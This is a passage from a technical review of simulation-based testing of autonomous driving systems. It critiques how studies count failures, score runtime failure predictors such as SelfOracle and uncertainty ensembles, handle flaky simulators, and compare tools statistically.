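| Braking for a pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 (23%) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Vehicle cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 (0%) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Changing lanes, 6 hours | 6 (22%) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

The real data from the pedestrian scenario follow the same pattern as the invented example. The surrogate method found twice as many failures as the computationally intensive simulator alone but covered far fewer clusters. SimFusion found the most failures and covered the most clusters in all three scenarios, although in the pedestrian scenario its failures were less evenly distributed across clusters than those from the simulator alone.

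A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that both the learned predictions and the use of two simulators contribute to these gains, although they attribute the gains to the predictions. SimFusion found only 17 percent more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22 percent more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario. If those percentages use the same kind of count as the table, random mixing provides about 70 percent of SimFusion's advantage over the more compute-intensive simulator.

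The budgets also leave out the time needed to train the classifiers. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spreading this time over six searches raises the time per failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone. A tester who ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, which is longer than with the slow simulator alone.

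SimFusion is less useful for showing that a drive is safe. When the researchers reran a sample of drives that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator on the more compute-intensive one, 20 percent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 percent failed for FrenetiX.

### Unavoidable crashes and undrivable roads

A search that is rewarded for crashes will find unfair ones if the scenario settings allow them. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking can't prevent the collision, but it will still be counted as an ADS failure. The search in SimFusion's pedestrian scenario controls the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross, so the limits on those settings determine how many such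 cases it can produce.

It is similarly unclear whether the tested car could have avoided some of Foresee's collisions. Foresee picks the nearest vehicle's new steering angle at random from the whole range that CARLA accepts. About 90 of its 122 collisions were sideways collisions with other vehicles, and in some of these, the other vehicle may have swerved into the tested car and left it no time to react. The researchers check that altered vehicles fit on the road and stay within the simulator's physical limits, but these checks don't show that the tested car could have avoided the crash.

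Other failures are easier to attribute to the ADS. In Foresee's runs on Apollo, a modular ADS, a nearby vehicle sometimes drifted into Apollo's lane. Apollo steered away sharply, began to weave and eventually hit a wall or a pole. A steadier response would probably have avoided the collision.

One way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to rerun the scenario with another driver, or with the same ADS configured differently. If any of these runs ends safely, the crash was avoidable, but it may still have been avoidable if they all crash, so this method gives a minimum number of avoidable crashes. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* cites earlier research on generating avoidable crashes, but the main results for MORLOT, Foresee and SimFusion do not separate avoidable crashes from other crashes.

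Even an unavoidable crash can show how well an ADS responds to a hazard. In the pedestrian example, prompt braking would reduce the impact speed from 50 to about 43 km/h, while a car that failed to notice the pedestrian would not slow down. An oracle that records only whether a collision occurred gives both cases the same result. Recording the impact speed as well would distinguish them.

For lane-keeping tests, the equivalent problem is a road that no car could follow. A car can take a flat bend at a speed of up to √(μ*gr*), where μ is the grip of the tyres, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *r* is the radius of the bend. With a grip of 0.8 and a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 45 km/h. A test that makes the car take this bend at 60 km/h will fail whatever the steering software does. But if the software also controls the speed, failing to slow down is a fault.

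The roads in the study by Birchler and colleagues include bends with a listed radius of 2, presumably in metres, which is too tight for an ordinary car. An ordering tool that learned to put such roads first would score well without finding any fault in the software. Testers can avoid this by rejecting impossible roads before the search begins and reporting how many they rejected.

Random generation is a necessary baseline partly because it shows how many failures come from the settings alone. If half of all random scenarios end in a crash, a tool that finds hundreds of crashes may be no better than random generation. The comparison is fair only if the tool and random generation use the same settings, validity checks, time budget and definition of a collision. MORLOT's apparent advantage disappeared once both used the same definition of a collision. SimFusion's evaluation has no random baseline,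 because all of its methods generate scenarios with the same search algorithm. It shows the benefit of mixing simulators, but not whether that search finds more failures than random generation would.

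## Scoring monitors that predict failures while the car drives

Testing never finds every failure, so researchers also build predictors that warn of failures while the car drives. Evaluators compare a predictor's alarms with the failures that followed. The predictor's score depends heavily on how early an alarm must come to count as correct and which parts of the drive the evaluators include.

### From a drive to labelled windows

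The evaluator records the monitor's scores during normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that only a small share of those scores, such as 1 or 5 percent, would trigger an alarm. The car then drives in harder conditions until it fails. The evaluator cuts the recording into windows of a few seconds, labels the window before each failure as positive and windows of uneventful driving as negative, and checks which windows contain an alarm.

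Suppose a car leaves the road after 60 seconds, and the monitor raises its only alarm at 58 seconds. If the positive window covers the last three seconds before the failure, the alarm counts as a detection. But a driver may need four seconds to take over. If the evaluator ends the window four seconds before the failure to allow for this, the window runs from 53 to 56 seconds and the same alarm counts as a miss.

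Longer windows make both detections and false alarms more likely. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 1 percent of images would do so at least once in 26 percent of 30-image windows and in 45 percent of 60-image windows. Alarms from real monitors come in clusters, so the effect is smaller, but a false alarm rate of 5 percent is still hard to interpret without the window length.

After a crash, the camera may show grass or a wall, which almost any monitor would flag as unusual. These images would inflate the monitor's correct detections if counted as positive and its false alarms if counted as normal, so evaluators usually discard the images, sometimes along with those from the first few seconds after the simulator puts the car back on the road.

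### What the scores measure

In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 windows, 20 come just before a failure. The monitor raises an alarm in 16 of them, so its true positive rate, or recall, is 80 percent. It also raises an alarm in 49 of the 980 normal windows, a false positive rate of 5 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 16 out of 65, or about 25 percent. If each window lasts three seconds, the recording lasts 50 minutes, and the driver gets a false alarm about once a minute.

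Precision falls as failures become rarer. With the same two rates but only 20 positive windows in 100,000, a monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms and have a precision of 0.3 percent. Evaluators provoke failures far more often than failures occur in traffic, so they measure much higher precision than a driver would experience.

All three numbers depend on the threshold, so many studies also report two metrics that cover every threshold. AUC-ROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random window before a failure has a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives roughly the share of positive windows, which is 0.02 in the invented recording.

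Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure. Researchers can calculate it only for failures that the monitor detected, so a monitor that misses every sudden failure may still have a long average lead time.

### SelfOracle

Researchers scored some early failure predictors against steering errors instead of crashes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict whether a driving model's steering or speed would differ from a human driver's by more than a set limit in the next two seconds. They trained the driving model and the predictor on separate data, because a driving model makes unusually few errors on its own training data, which would have left too few failures for training the predictor.

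*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) set the failure limit at five degrees of steering-wheel error. Hecker and colleagues' driving model was off by 3.66 degrees on average, so many ordinary moments would probably count as failures under that limit.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) defines a failure as a collision or a departure from the road. Its monitor, SelfOracle, has become a standard baseline, and later studies have reused the paper's simulator, recordings and method of setting the alarm threshold.

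SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it only on images from normal driving, so it reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and its reconstruction. SelfOracle averages this error over several consecutive images so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

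Stocco, Weiss and colleagues set the threshold without examples of failures by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In their example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038, with 5 percent of it above 0.056 and 1 percent above 0.065. A tester who accepts alarms on 1 percent of normal images would therefore set the threshold at 0.065.

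The researchers tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator with three steering models, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each model drove two laps on each of three tracks in sunshine and in seven harder conditions, which combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted only if it came five to eight seconds before a failure (a window of 30 images ending 50 images before the failure, at ten images a second). They also ignored the 60 images after each failure.

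The study's dataset has 765 labelled failures, but only 526 appear in the main results. A failure can have a positive window only if it happens at least 140 images (about 12 to 14 seconds of driving) after the previous one, so the others probably happened too soon.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues compared several versions of SelfOracle with the input check from *DeepRoad* (2018), a system that mainly tests driving models by changing the weather in images. The check uses a pre-trained network to describe each image, compresses the description to three numbers, and measures the distance to the most similar training images. DeepRoad's code was not available, so they wrote their own version and gave it five times as many training images as the original. The table shows results in the harder conditions with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms.

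| Monitor | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Failures detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.32 | 405 of 526 (77%) | 1,027 | 28% |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.31 | 381 of 526 (72%) | 898 | 30% |
| SelfOracle, image sequences | 0.92 | 0.33 | 50 of 513 (10%) | 109 | 31% |
| DeepRoad's input check | 0.80 | 0.16 | 172 of 526 (33%) | 1,246 | 12% |

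The version that used image sequences had the highest AUC-PR but missed nine in ten failures because its fitted threshold was far too high. It raised no false alarms in normal driving, although the target rate was 5 percent. A good AUC shows that a useful threshold exists, but the evaluator still has to check whether the method would find it without seeing any failures.

The paper's introduction combines the 77 percent detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving, but the two figures come from different thresholds. The threshold that detected 77 percent of failures had a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent in normal driving. The threshold meant to give a 1 percent false alarm rate detected 56 percent of failures.

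The number of false alarms also depends on how consecutive alarms are counted. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues assumed that an alarm would hand control to a backup, so they counted the first false alarm and dropped any that directly followed it. The harder drives contained 16,242 normal windows, according to the results for a version of SelfOracle that raised no alarms. The variational autoencoder raised no alarm in 7,622 of these. If all the dropped windows were repeated alarms, as the paper's description implies, it raised an alarm in 53 percent of normal windows, compared with 28 percent for DeepRoad's check.

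Merging repeated alarms is reasonable if one takeover deals with the whole episode. But the paper's false alarm rate of 12 percent would seem too low to a driver who had to steer for half of a safe journey in the rain. SelfOracle still seems better than DeepRoad's check on this stricter count. At its 1 percent setting, SelfOracle raised alarms in about 31 percent of normal windows and detected 56 percent of failures, while DeepRoad's check raised almost as many alarms and detected 33 percent of failures.

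SelfOracle's AUC-PR stayed nearly as high when the researchers moved the window back to about six seconds before the failure. They warn that this may be due to the test tracks, where the weather worsened gradually over a 60-second cycle. The images were unusual long before the car failed, so a monitor that only recognised snow would also have appeared to predict failures well in advance.

### ThirdEye and uncertainty estimates

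SelfOracle's score depends only on the camera images, so the same images would get the same score whether the steering model was good or bad. ThirdEye addresses this by using the steering model's attention maps. In its best version, the score measures how much the map changes from one image to the next.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with two measures of uncertainty. These were Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, and a deep ensemble, which runs several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. If five copies steer at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees, they largely agree, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If they steer at -3, 1, 2, 4 and 6 degrees, the standard deviation is 3 degrees,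 and the monitor should raise an alarm.

The researchers used recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, with 265 failures. These came from SelfOracle's severe weather, from milder rain, fog and snow, and from faulty models, made by mutation, that drove in sunshine. They looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table shows average recall, followed by precision, in percent.

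| Monitor | Severe weather | Milder weather | Faulty models in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

The ensembles did best overall. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. The paper describes ThirdEye as 105 times slower than ensembles. If that refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye would process fewer than four images a second on the computer used in the study.

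The advantage shrinks as the lead time grows, and averaging over the three lead times hides how much. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, the speed in these drives. At three seconds in milder weather, the ensemble of 50 detected 70 percent of failures, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye each detected 62 percent.

The study's main score, F3, combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight. The invented monitor with 80 percent recall and 25 percent precision would have an F3 of 65 percent, about the same as ThirdEye's average of 66. Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold by its F3 on the same failures they reported. As a result, ThirdEye's threshold allowed 5 percent false alarms in normal driving, while the ensembles' threshold allowed 0.1 percent. Reporting every monitor's recall at the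 same false alarm rate would make the comparison easier to interpret.

The results for faulty models are also hard to interpret. The researchers computed the uncertainty scores from existing recordings, using newly trained networks that they kept only if the networks drove several laps without trouble. The ensemble was therefore apparently scoring a recording of a drive by a different, faulty model. Its members may have disagreed because the car was already close to the edge of the road. That is useful to detect, but it doesn't show that the faulty model itself was uncertain.

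### The same monitor under two sets of rules

SelfOracle's scores in the 2019 and 2024 studies show how much a monitor's score depends on the scoring rules. Both rows in the table are for a variational autoencoder that monitored DAVE-2 in severe weather, with the threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate.

| Study | When an alarm counts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco, Weiss and colleagues | About 5 to 8 seconds before the failure | 55% | 37% |
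| Grewal and colleagues | 1 to 3 seconds before the failure | 95% | 72% |

The later deadline probably explains much of the higher recall, although the two studies also differ in other ways. Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's frame rate instead of always using 15 images, and report that this alone changed the scores of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. A new monitor's results are therefore comparable with these baselines only if its developers rerun the baselines under the same rules as the new monitor.

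The studies may have counted false alarms for their precision figures in different kinds of drive. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues counted them in bad weather. Grewal and colleagues define false alarms as those raised in sunny drives by a sound model, but report measuring precision in anomalous conditions. If their definition is right, a monitor could raise constant alarms in harmless snow without losing precision.

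### Harmless surprises and familiar failures

SelfOracle, like surprise adequacy, relies on the assumption that a model fails on inputs unlike its training data. But a car may drive safely through conditions it has never seen, such as snow, and it may fail on an ordinary road in sunshine because it never learned to drive there properly. Three seconds ahead, SelfOracle detected only 41 percent of these failures by faulty models, compared with 89 percent of failures in severe weather.

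A good evaluation needs drives of every kind, but neither study clearly has all four.

| Drives | Stocco, Weiss and colleagues | Grewal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, no failure | Yes | Yes |
| Normal conditions, failure | No | Yes |
| Bad weather, no failure | Yes | Unclear |
| Bad weather, failure | Yes | Yes |

A test needs safe drives in bad weather, because otherwise a monitor that only detects rain could appear to predict failures. It also needs failures in normal conditions, or a monitor that uses no information from the driving model will appear sufficient. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns readable rules for the conditions in which a perception component can't be trusted. An evaluator still has to check whether an unreliable output would endanger the car.

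### Forecasting the distance to a violation

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, make the same point with a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck. The car still keeps a safe distance, so an alarm would be pointless. They propose forecasting a safety metric, a number that is negative while the vehicle is safe and reaches zero when the vehicle violates a requirement.

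One of the two test systems steers a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. The metric is the aircraft's distance from the line minus 5, so at 4.2 metres it is −0.8. The forecaster receives recent values of the metric, the network's recent outputs and details of the scenario, such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of likely values for each of the coming moments, and the monitor raises an alarm if a value from the pessimistic end of a range reaches zero. For example, it would raise an alarm if the middle forecast were −0.3 and the pessimistic one were 0.1.

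The researchers simulated 1,996 taxiing scenarios and also used lane-keeping data from the ThirdEye study. Of the four forecasting models they compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for time series, predicted imminent violations most accurately on both datasets. This result holds for forecasts that reach only as far ahead as the minimum reaction time. Longer forecasts would give more warning, but the researchers expected them to be less accurate.

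This method doesn't need the network's weights or training data, and it can distinguish a harmless error from a dangerous one. But it needs the car's true distance from the centre line while the car is moving, which the researchers take from GPS positions. A car that can measure this distance reliably could also warn the driver by extrapolating from its last few positions, so a forecaster should have to outperform simple extrapolation.

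The definition of a violation can also make the task look easier than it is. In many simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. As written, the definition counts a forecast window as a violation if the metric reaches zero at any point in it, even if the aircraft was already over the limit at the start. It is easy to forecast that an aircraft already off course will still be off course a moment later, so evaluators should report first violations separately.

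### Counting images or whole drives

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a monitor for Apollo, a modular ADS. The monitor reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules produce, and predicts whether the car will collide within three seconds. *EvoEye* tests it in the CARLA simulator, on a highway where other cars cut in and at an intersection without protected turns.

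With the threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate, the monitor detected 49 percent of the dangerous images on the highway, with a precision of 22 percent. That precision is much better than guessing, because only 3.8 percent of the highway images were dangerous. A SelfOracle-style autoencoder detected 11 percent, but it used the same module messages as the monitor instead of camera images, so we can't conclude much from this about SelfOracle itself.

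The results are very different when each drive counts once. The table shows how many drives had at least one alarm at the same threshold, calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Monitor | Highway collisions, of 25 | Safe highway drives, of 50 | Intersection collisions, of 99 | Safe intersection drives, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye's monitor | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
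| Safe-distance rules | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| An alarm in every drive | 25 | 50 | 99 | 33 |

EvoEye's monitor raised a false alarm in 84 percent of safe highway drives, although these drives lasted only about 20 seconds on average. Its F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, was 54 percent for whole highway drives, while one that raised an alarm in every drive would score 50. At the intersection, EvoEye's monitor would score 88 and the one that always raised an alarm would score 86. At this threshold the monitor hardly distinguishes safe drives from dangerous ones, though Cheng and colleagues describe its detection as reliable. Lowering the target to 1 percent reduced the false alarms to 30 of the 50 safe highway drives, but the monitor then missed four of the 25 collisions.

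They recognise that chance alarms can inflate recall. The safe-distance rules flagged three highway drives that ended in a collision, but every alarm came on an image labelled safe. The same problem affects lead time. EvoEye's median warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but only images from the last three seconds count as dangerous, so at least half of these successful warnings were false alarms in the image-level results.

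The second half of EvoEye chooses new simulations in which the current monitor makes large errors, then retrains the monitor on them. With the same six-hour budget, this raised F1 by up to 13.2 points more than random or collision-seeking choices did, measured on dangerous moments the monitor had previously missed. Any new false alarms would count against this gain, since they are the most damaging errors for these monitors.

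### Alarms that prevent the failure they predict

If an alarm triggers a backup system that keeps the car on the road, the recording shows an alarm with no failure after it, which looks like a false alarm. Most evaluations avoid this problem by not acting on alarms, so the car carries on and either fails or doesn't. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues did this by scoring recordings, and left the backup system to future work. This approach makes it clear whether a failure followed each alarm, but it can't show whether anyone could have used the warning.

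A simulator can run each drive twice, once with the monitor's alarms ignored and once with a backup that brakes after each alarm. In a hypothetical test of 100 drives, the car crashes in 20 when the alarms are ignored. With the backup, it crashes in four of those 20 and in two of the other 80, where sudden braking causes a collision from behind. The monitor and backup together reduce crashes from 20 to six. Researchers who scored the alarms from recordings of the drives without the backup would count those that caused the two new crashes as ordinary false alarms.

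*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates a monitor that predicts the consequences of a planned command and blocks the command if it would make the car unsafe or prevent it from completing its route. The study injects faulty commands and measures how often the car still completes its mission with the fallback switched on. Success depended on both early detection and effective recovery, so a poor result can come from a late alarm or from a fallback that handled a timely alarm badly. Replacing the real monitor with one that always raises the alarm on time would separate the two causes.

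## Checking that results hold beyond one simulator, one run and one model

A crash in a simulator may not happen again when the same scenario is rerun, moved to another simulator, tried with a physical car on a track, or driven by a different model. An evaluator has to check all four before drawing a general conclusion from the crash.

### When the same scenario gives different results

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this happens in five test setups. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each setup (100 for the slowest) and ran each scenario ten times, fixing the random seed where the simulator allowed it. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the verdict changed between runs.

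| Simulator and driver | Leaving the lane | Too close to a vehicle | Too close to a fixed object | Missing the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, its own autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, its own driver, in town traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, its own driver, on an empty road | 1% | – | – | – |

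The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the large difference between them comes from the scenarios. Lane-keeping tests on an empty road are fairly repeatable, but tests in town traffic may not be. Amini and colleagues also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but they tested each simulator with a different driver, which could explain the difference.

Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios. Only one was physically impossible (the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground). Eleven showed unstable control, such as a car suddenly turning in circles, and the other 28 showed ordinary small differences, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs and just missing it in others. The researchers argue that testers should investigate such cases instead of discarding them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based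 Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes the usual practice of removing flaky tests (1 to 5 percent in that study) from the dataset. This makes the data cleaner but probably also removes the borderline scenarios that are hardest to predict.

Finding flaky scenarios takes a lot of computing time. The 41,000 runs would take about 78 days on one computer. Repeating each scenario fewer times leaves many flaky ones undetected, even when a noticeable change in a safety score is enough to call a scenario flaky. Two runs per scenario revealed 37 percent of the flaky scenarios for CARLA's autopilot, 44 percent for Pylot and 71 percent for BeamNG's driver in traffic. Four runs revealed 66, 70 and 90 percent.

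Amini and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which scenarios are worth running again. For Pylot, this cut the number of runs from 10,000 to 3,631, although the worst driving it found was slightly less extreme than with ten runs of every scenario. But they trained the classifiers on scenarios they had already run ten times, and each combination of simulator and driver needs its own classifier. The method saves time only if a tester uses the same combination repeatedly.

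A single run can also miss most of the failures. With Pylot, running each scenario once found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while ten runs found 66. For CARLA's autopilot, the paper reports that a single run of each scenario found none, while ten runs found 645. These counts are harder to believe, because only about 66 scenarios had verdicts that changed between runs, so nearly 580 must have failed every time.

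Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a newer version of Transfuser. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of safety violations changed between runs, and 96 scenarios (44 percent) were flaky. This definition also counts differences that don't change the verdict, since a car that hits two vehicles in one run and one in the next has failed both times. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driver, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

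In one run of one of the flakiest CARLA scenarios, another vehicle pulls ahead of the tested car and cuts in, causing a severe collision. In a second run, that vehicle is still slightly behind when it cuts in, and the tested car recovers from a lighter impact and finishes the route. A model could therefore gain or lose points on this benchmark without any change in how well it drives.

Osikowicz and colleagues report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10 percent after 12 seconds. Small differences can produce this low figure, because they multiply the similarities of all the observations and driving commands so far. There are 480 of these in 12 seconds, so an average similarity of 99.5 percent is enough to bring the product down to about 10 percent. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs had diverged by the third observation, so the problem mostly lies in how CARLA sets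 up a scenario, and its developers may be able to fix much of it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as further sources of variation.

Testers can also reproduce a failure without repeating the whole drive. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages between a driving system's modules and uses them to run the planning module alone. This reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full simulations and took 44 to 78 percent less time. Replaying a failure this way makes it easier to investigate but doesn't show how often it would occur in new drives. The method also needs a separate planning module, which an end-to-end steering model doesn't have.

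Flakiness mainly threatens results from closed-loop driving, especially failure counts, the time to the first failure and verdicts close to a limit. One of the two exceptions in Ul Haq and colleagues' offline comparison barely passed online and could easily have failed on a second run. Contests that score orderings against stored verdicts have a similar weakness, since a stored "pass" may come from a lucky run. Tests on recorded images are much less prone to flakiness because the images never change. Amini and colleagues detected no randomness in the outputs of their two neural driving systems.

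### How many runs a comparison needs

A car that fails a scenario one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At half an hour per run, that takes more than 14 hours for a single scenario, so researchers can do this only for very important scenarios.

Researchers comparing two search tools have to repeat the entire search, because failures within one search tend to resemble each other. Suppose that in five runs each, tool A finds 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 failures, and tool B finds 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Tool A finds 30 percent more on average, but the ranges overlap.

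A common test for such data is the Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It uses only the order of the results, so one unusually good run can't dominate, and it doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. In this example the p-value is 0.22, so two equally good tools would differ at least this much about one time in five.

Researchers also need an effect size, which measures how much the tools differ. One such measure is the Vargha–Delaney statistic, A12, the chance that a random run of tool A finds more than a random run of tool B, with ties counted as half. Tool A finds more in 19 of the 25 possible pairings, so A12 is 0.76. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.71 or more large. With 20 runs of each tool and the same A12, the p-value would be about 0.005.

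A12 doesn't show how many more failures one tool finds than another. If tool A always found 101 failures and tool B always found 100, A12 would be 1, so a study should report the averages too.

With three runs of each tool, the p-value can't fall below 0.1 even if every run of one tool beats every run of the other. The Foresee evaluation used three runs, so its totals could not reach the usual 0.05 significance level on this test. SimFusion's six runs are enough to detect a very clear difference. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an A12 of 0.71, a study needs about 30 runs of each tool, which takes 240 hours for two tools at four hours per run.

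The runs also have to be independent. Amini and colleagues repeated their searches 20 times and compared the final results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired values. With 20 pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is about 0.000002, but their paper reports values around 10⁻⁹ and even 10⁻¹⁵⁶. The value 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ appears repeatedly, and the test gives that value when 50 pairs all favour the same method. Each search had 50 steps, so the researchers probably compared steps instead of searches. The steps aren't independent, because each one records the best result so far and is therefore nearly the same as the one before.

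Flaky simulators can change the absolute numbers in earlier studies without changing the comparisons between tools, provided flakiness affects both tools equally. But a search tool may favour scenarios that fail only occasionally. If it ran 1,000 scenarios that each fail 2 percent of the time, it would report about 20 failures, and probably none of them would recur in a second run. Rerunning every reported failure, as Sorokin and colleagues did, would expose the problem. Repeated runs can't correct an unfair rule, however. With the original collision check, MORLOT would have kept its advantage over random generation no matter how many times the tools were run.

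### Combining two simulators

Repeating a scenario in one simulator doesn't reveal the errors that the simulator makes every time. Companies with enough money build a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of their own vehicle, but this can take up to five years. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) instead propose using two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings.

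One study used BeamNG and Udacity's simulator, which calculate physics differently, to test versions of Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on 10,260 generated roads. The researchers trained each model on images from both simulators and the target vehicle. A search tool generated difficult roads in each simulator, and the researchers then ran those roads in the other. They grouped the roads by number of turns and curve sharpness, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group.

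The method combines the simulators by multiplying their failure rates. If the car fails on 80 percent of a group of roads in BeamNG and 50 percent in Udacity, the combined score is 0.4. If it never fails in one simulator, the score is zero, so the method ignores failures that only one simulator reproduces, even if that simulator is right. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests that agreement could also reduce flakiness, because tests on which simulators agree should be more reliable.

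The researchers checked the predictions against a digital twin of the Donkey Car, the small radio-controlled car from the 2023 replication, not against the physical car. The table shows AUC-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Random guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2. "Translated" means an image-translation network made the simulated images look like photographs from the real track.

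| Model and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, translated | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.597 |

Combining the two simulators gave the best results in four of the six cases, but on average it was barely better than using BeamNG alone. Its main benefit is that testers don't risk choosing the worse simulator, which they can't identify in advance without a digital twin, but it requires twice as many runs. A comparison with predictions based only on the sharpness of the curves would also have been useful, since sharp curves are difficult in any simulator.

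Recording how far the car strayed sometimes improved failure prediction more than adding a second simulator. For Chauffeur with simulated images, the largest distance from the lane centre in BeamNG predicted the twin's failures with an AUC-PR of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for BeamNG's failure rate. Adding Udacity made no difference. For Dave-2, the distance was no better a predictor than the failure rate.

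Most results on failure predictors may not hold in a different simulator. The main tests of SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the uncertainty measures all used Udacity's simulator, so researchers can't tell from those tests whether the same monitor would perform best in another. Results from less detailed simulators may not hold either, since few of the failures that Sorokin and colleagues found in them recurred in more detailed ones.

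### From the simulator to a physical car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured the reality gap, the difference between behaviour in a simulator and behaviour on a physical vehicle. They used a Donkey Car, which is one sixteenth the size of an ordinary car, and its digital twin. The neural networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch had to keep both cars on a closed track without traffic, first in normal conditions and then with corrupted or adversarial camera images.

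The physical car can't measure its distance from the centre of the track, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it from an image. For training data, they used CycleGAN to make simulated images with known distances look real. They also measured each model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

In normal driving, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulator and on the physical car, but the car's path and the models' uncertainty differed. Both results can hold because two drives can contain the same steering angles at different moments, and a correct turn that comes a second late can take the car off the track. Part of the difference may also come from the measurements. The distance on the physical car was an estimate, and the researchers calculated uncertainty from 16 passes through the network on the physical car and 64 in the simulator,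 which makes the physical values about twice as noisy.

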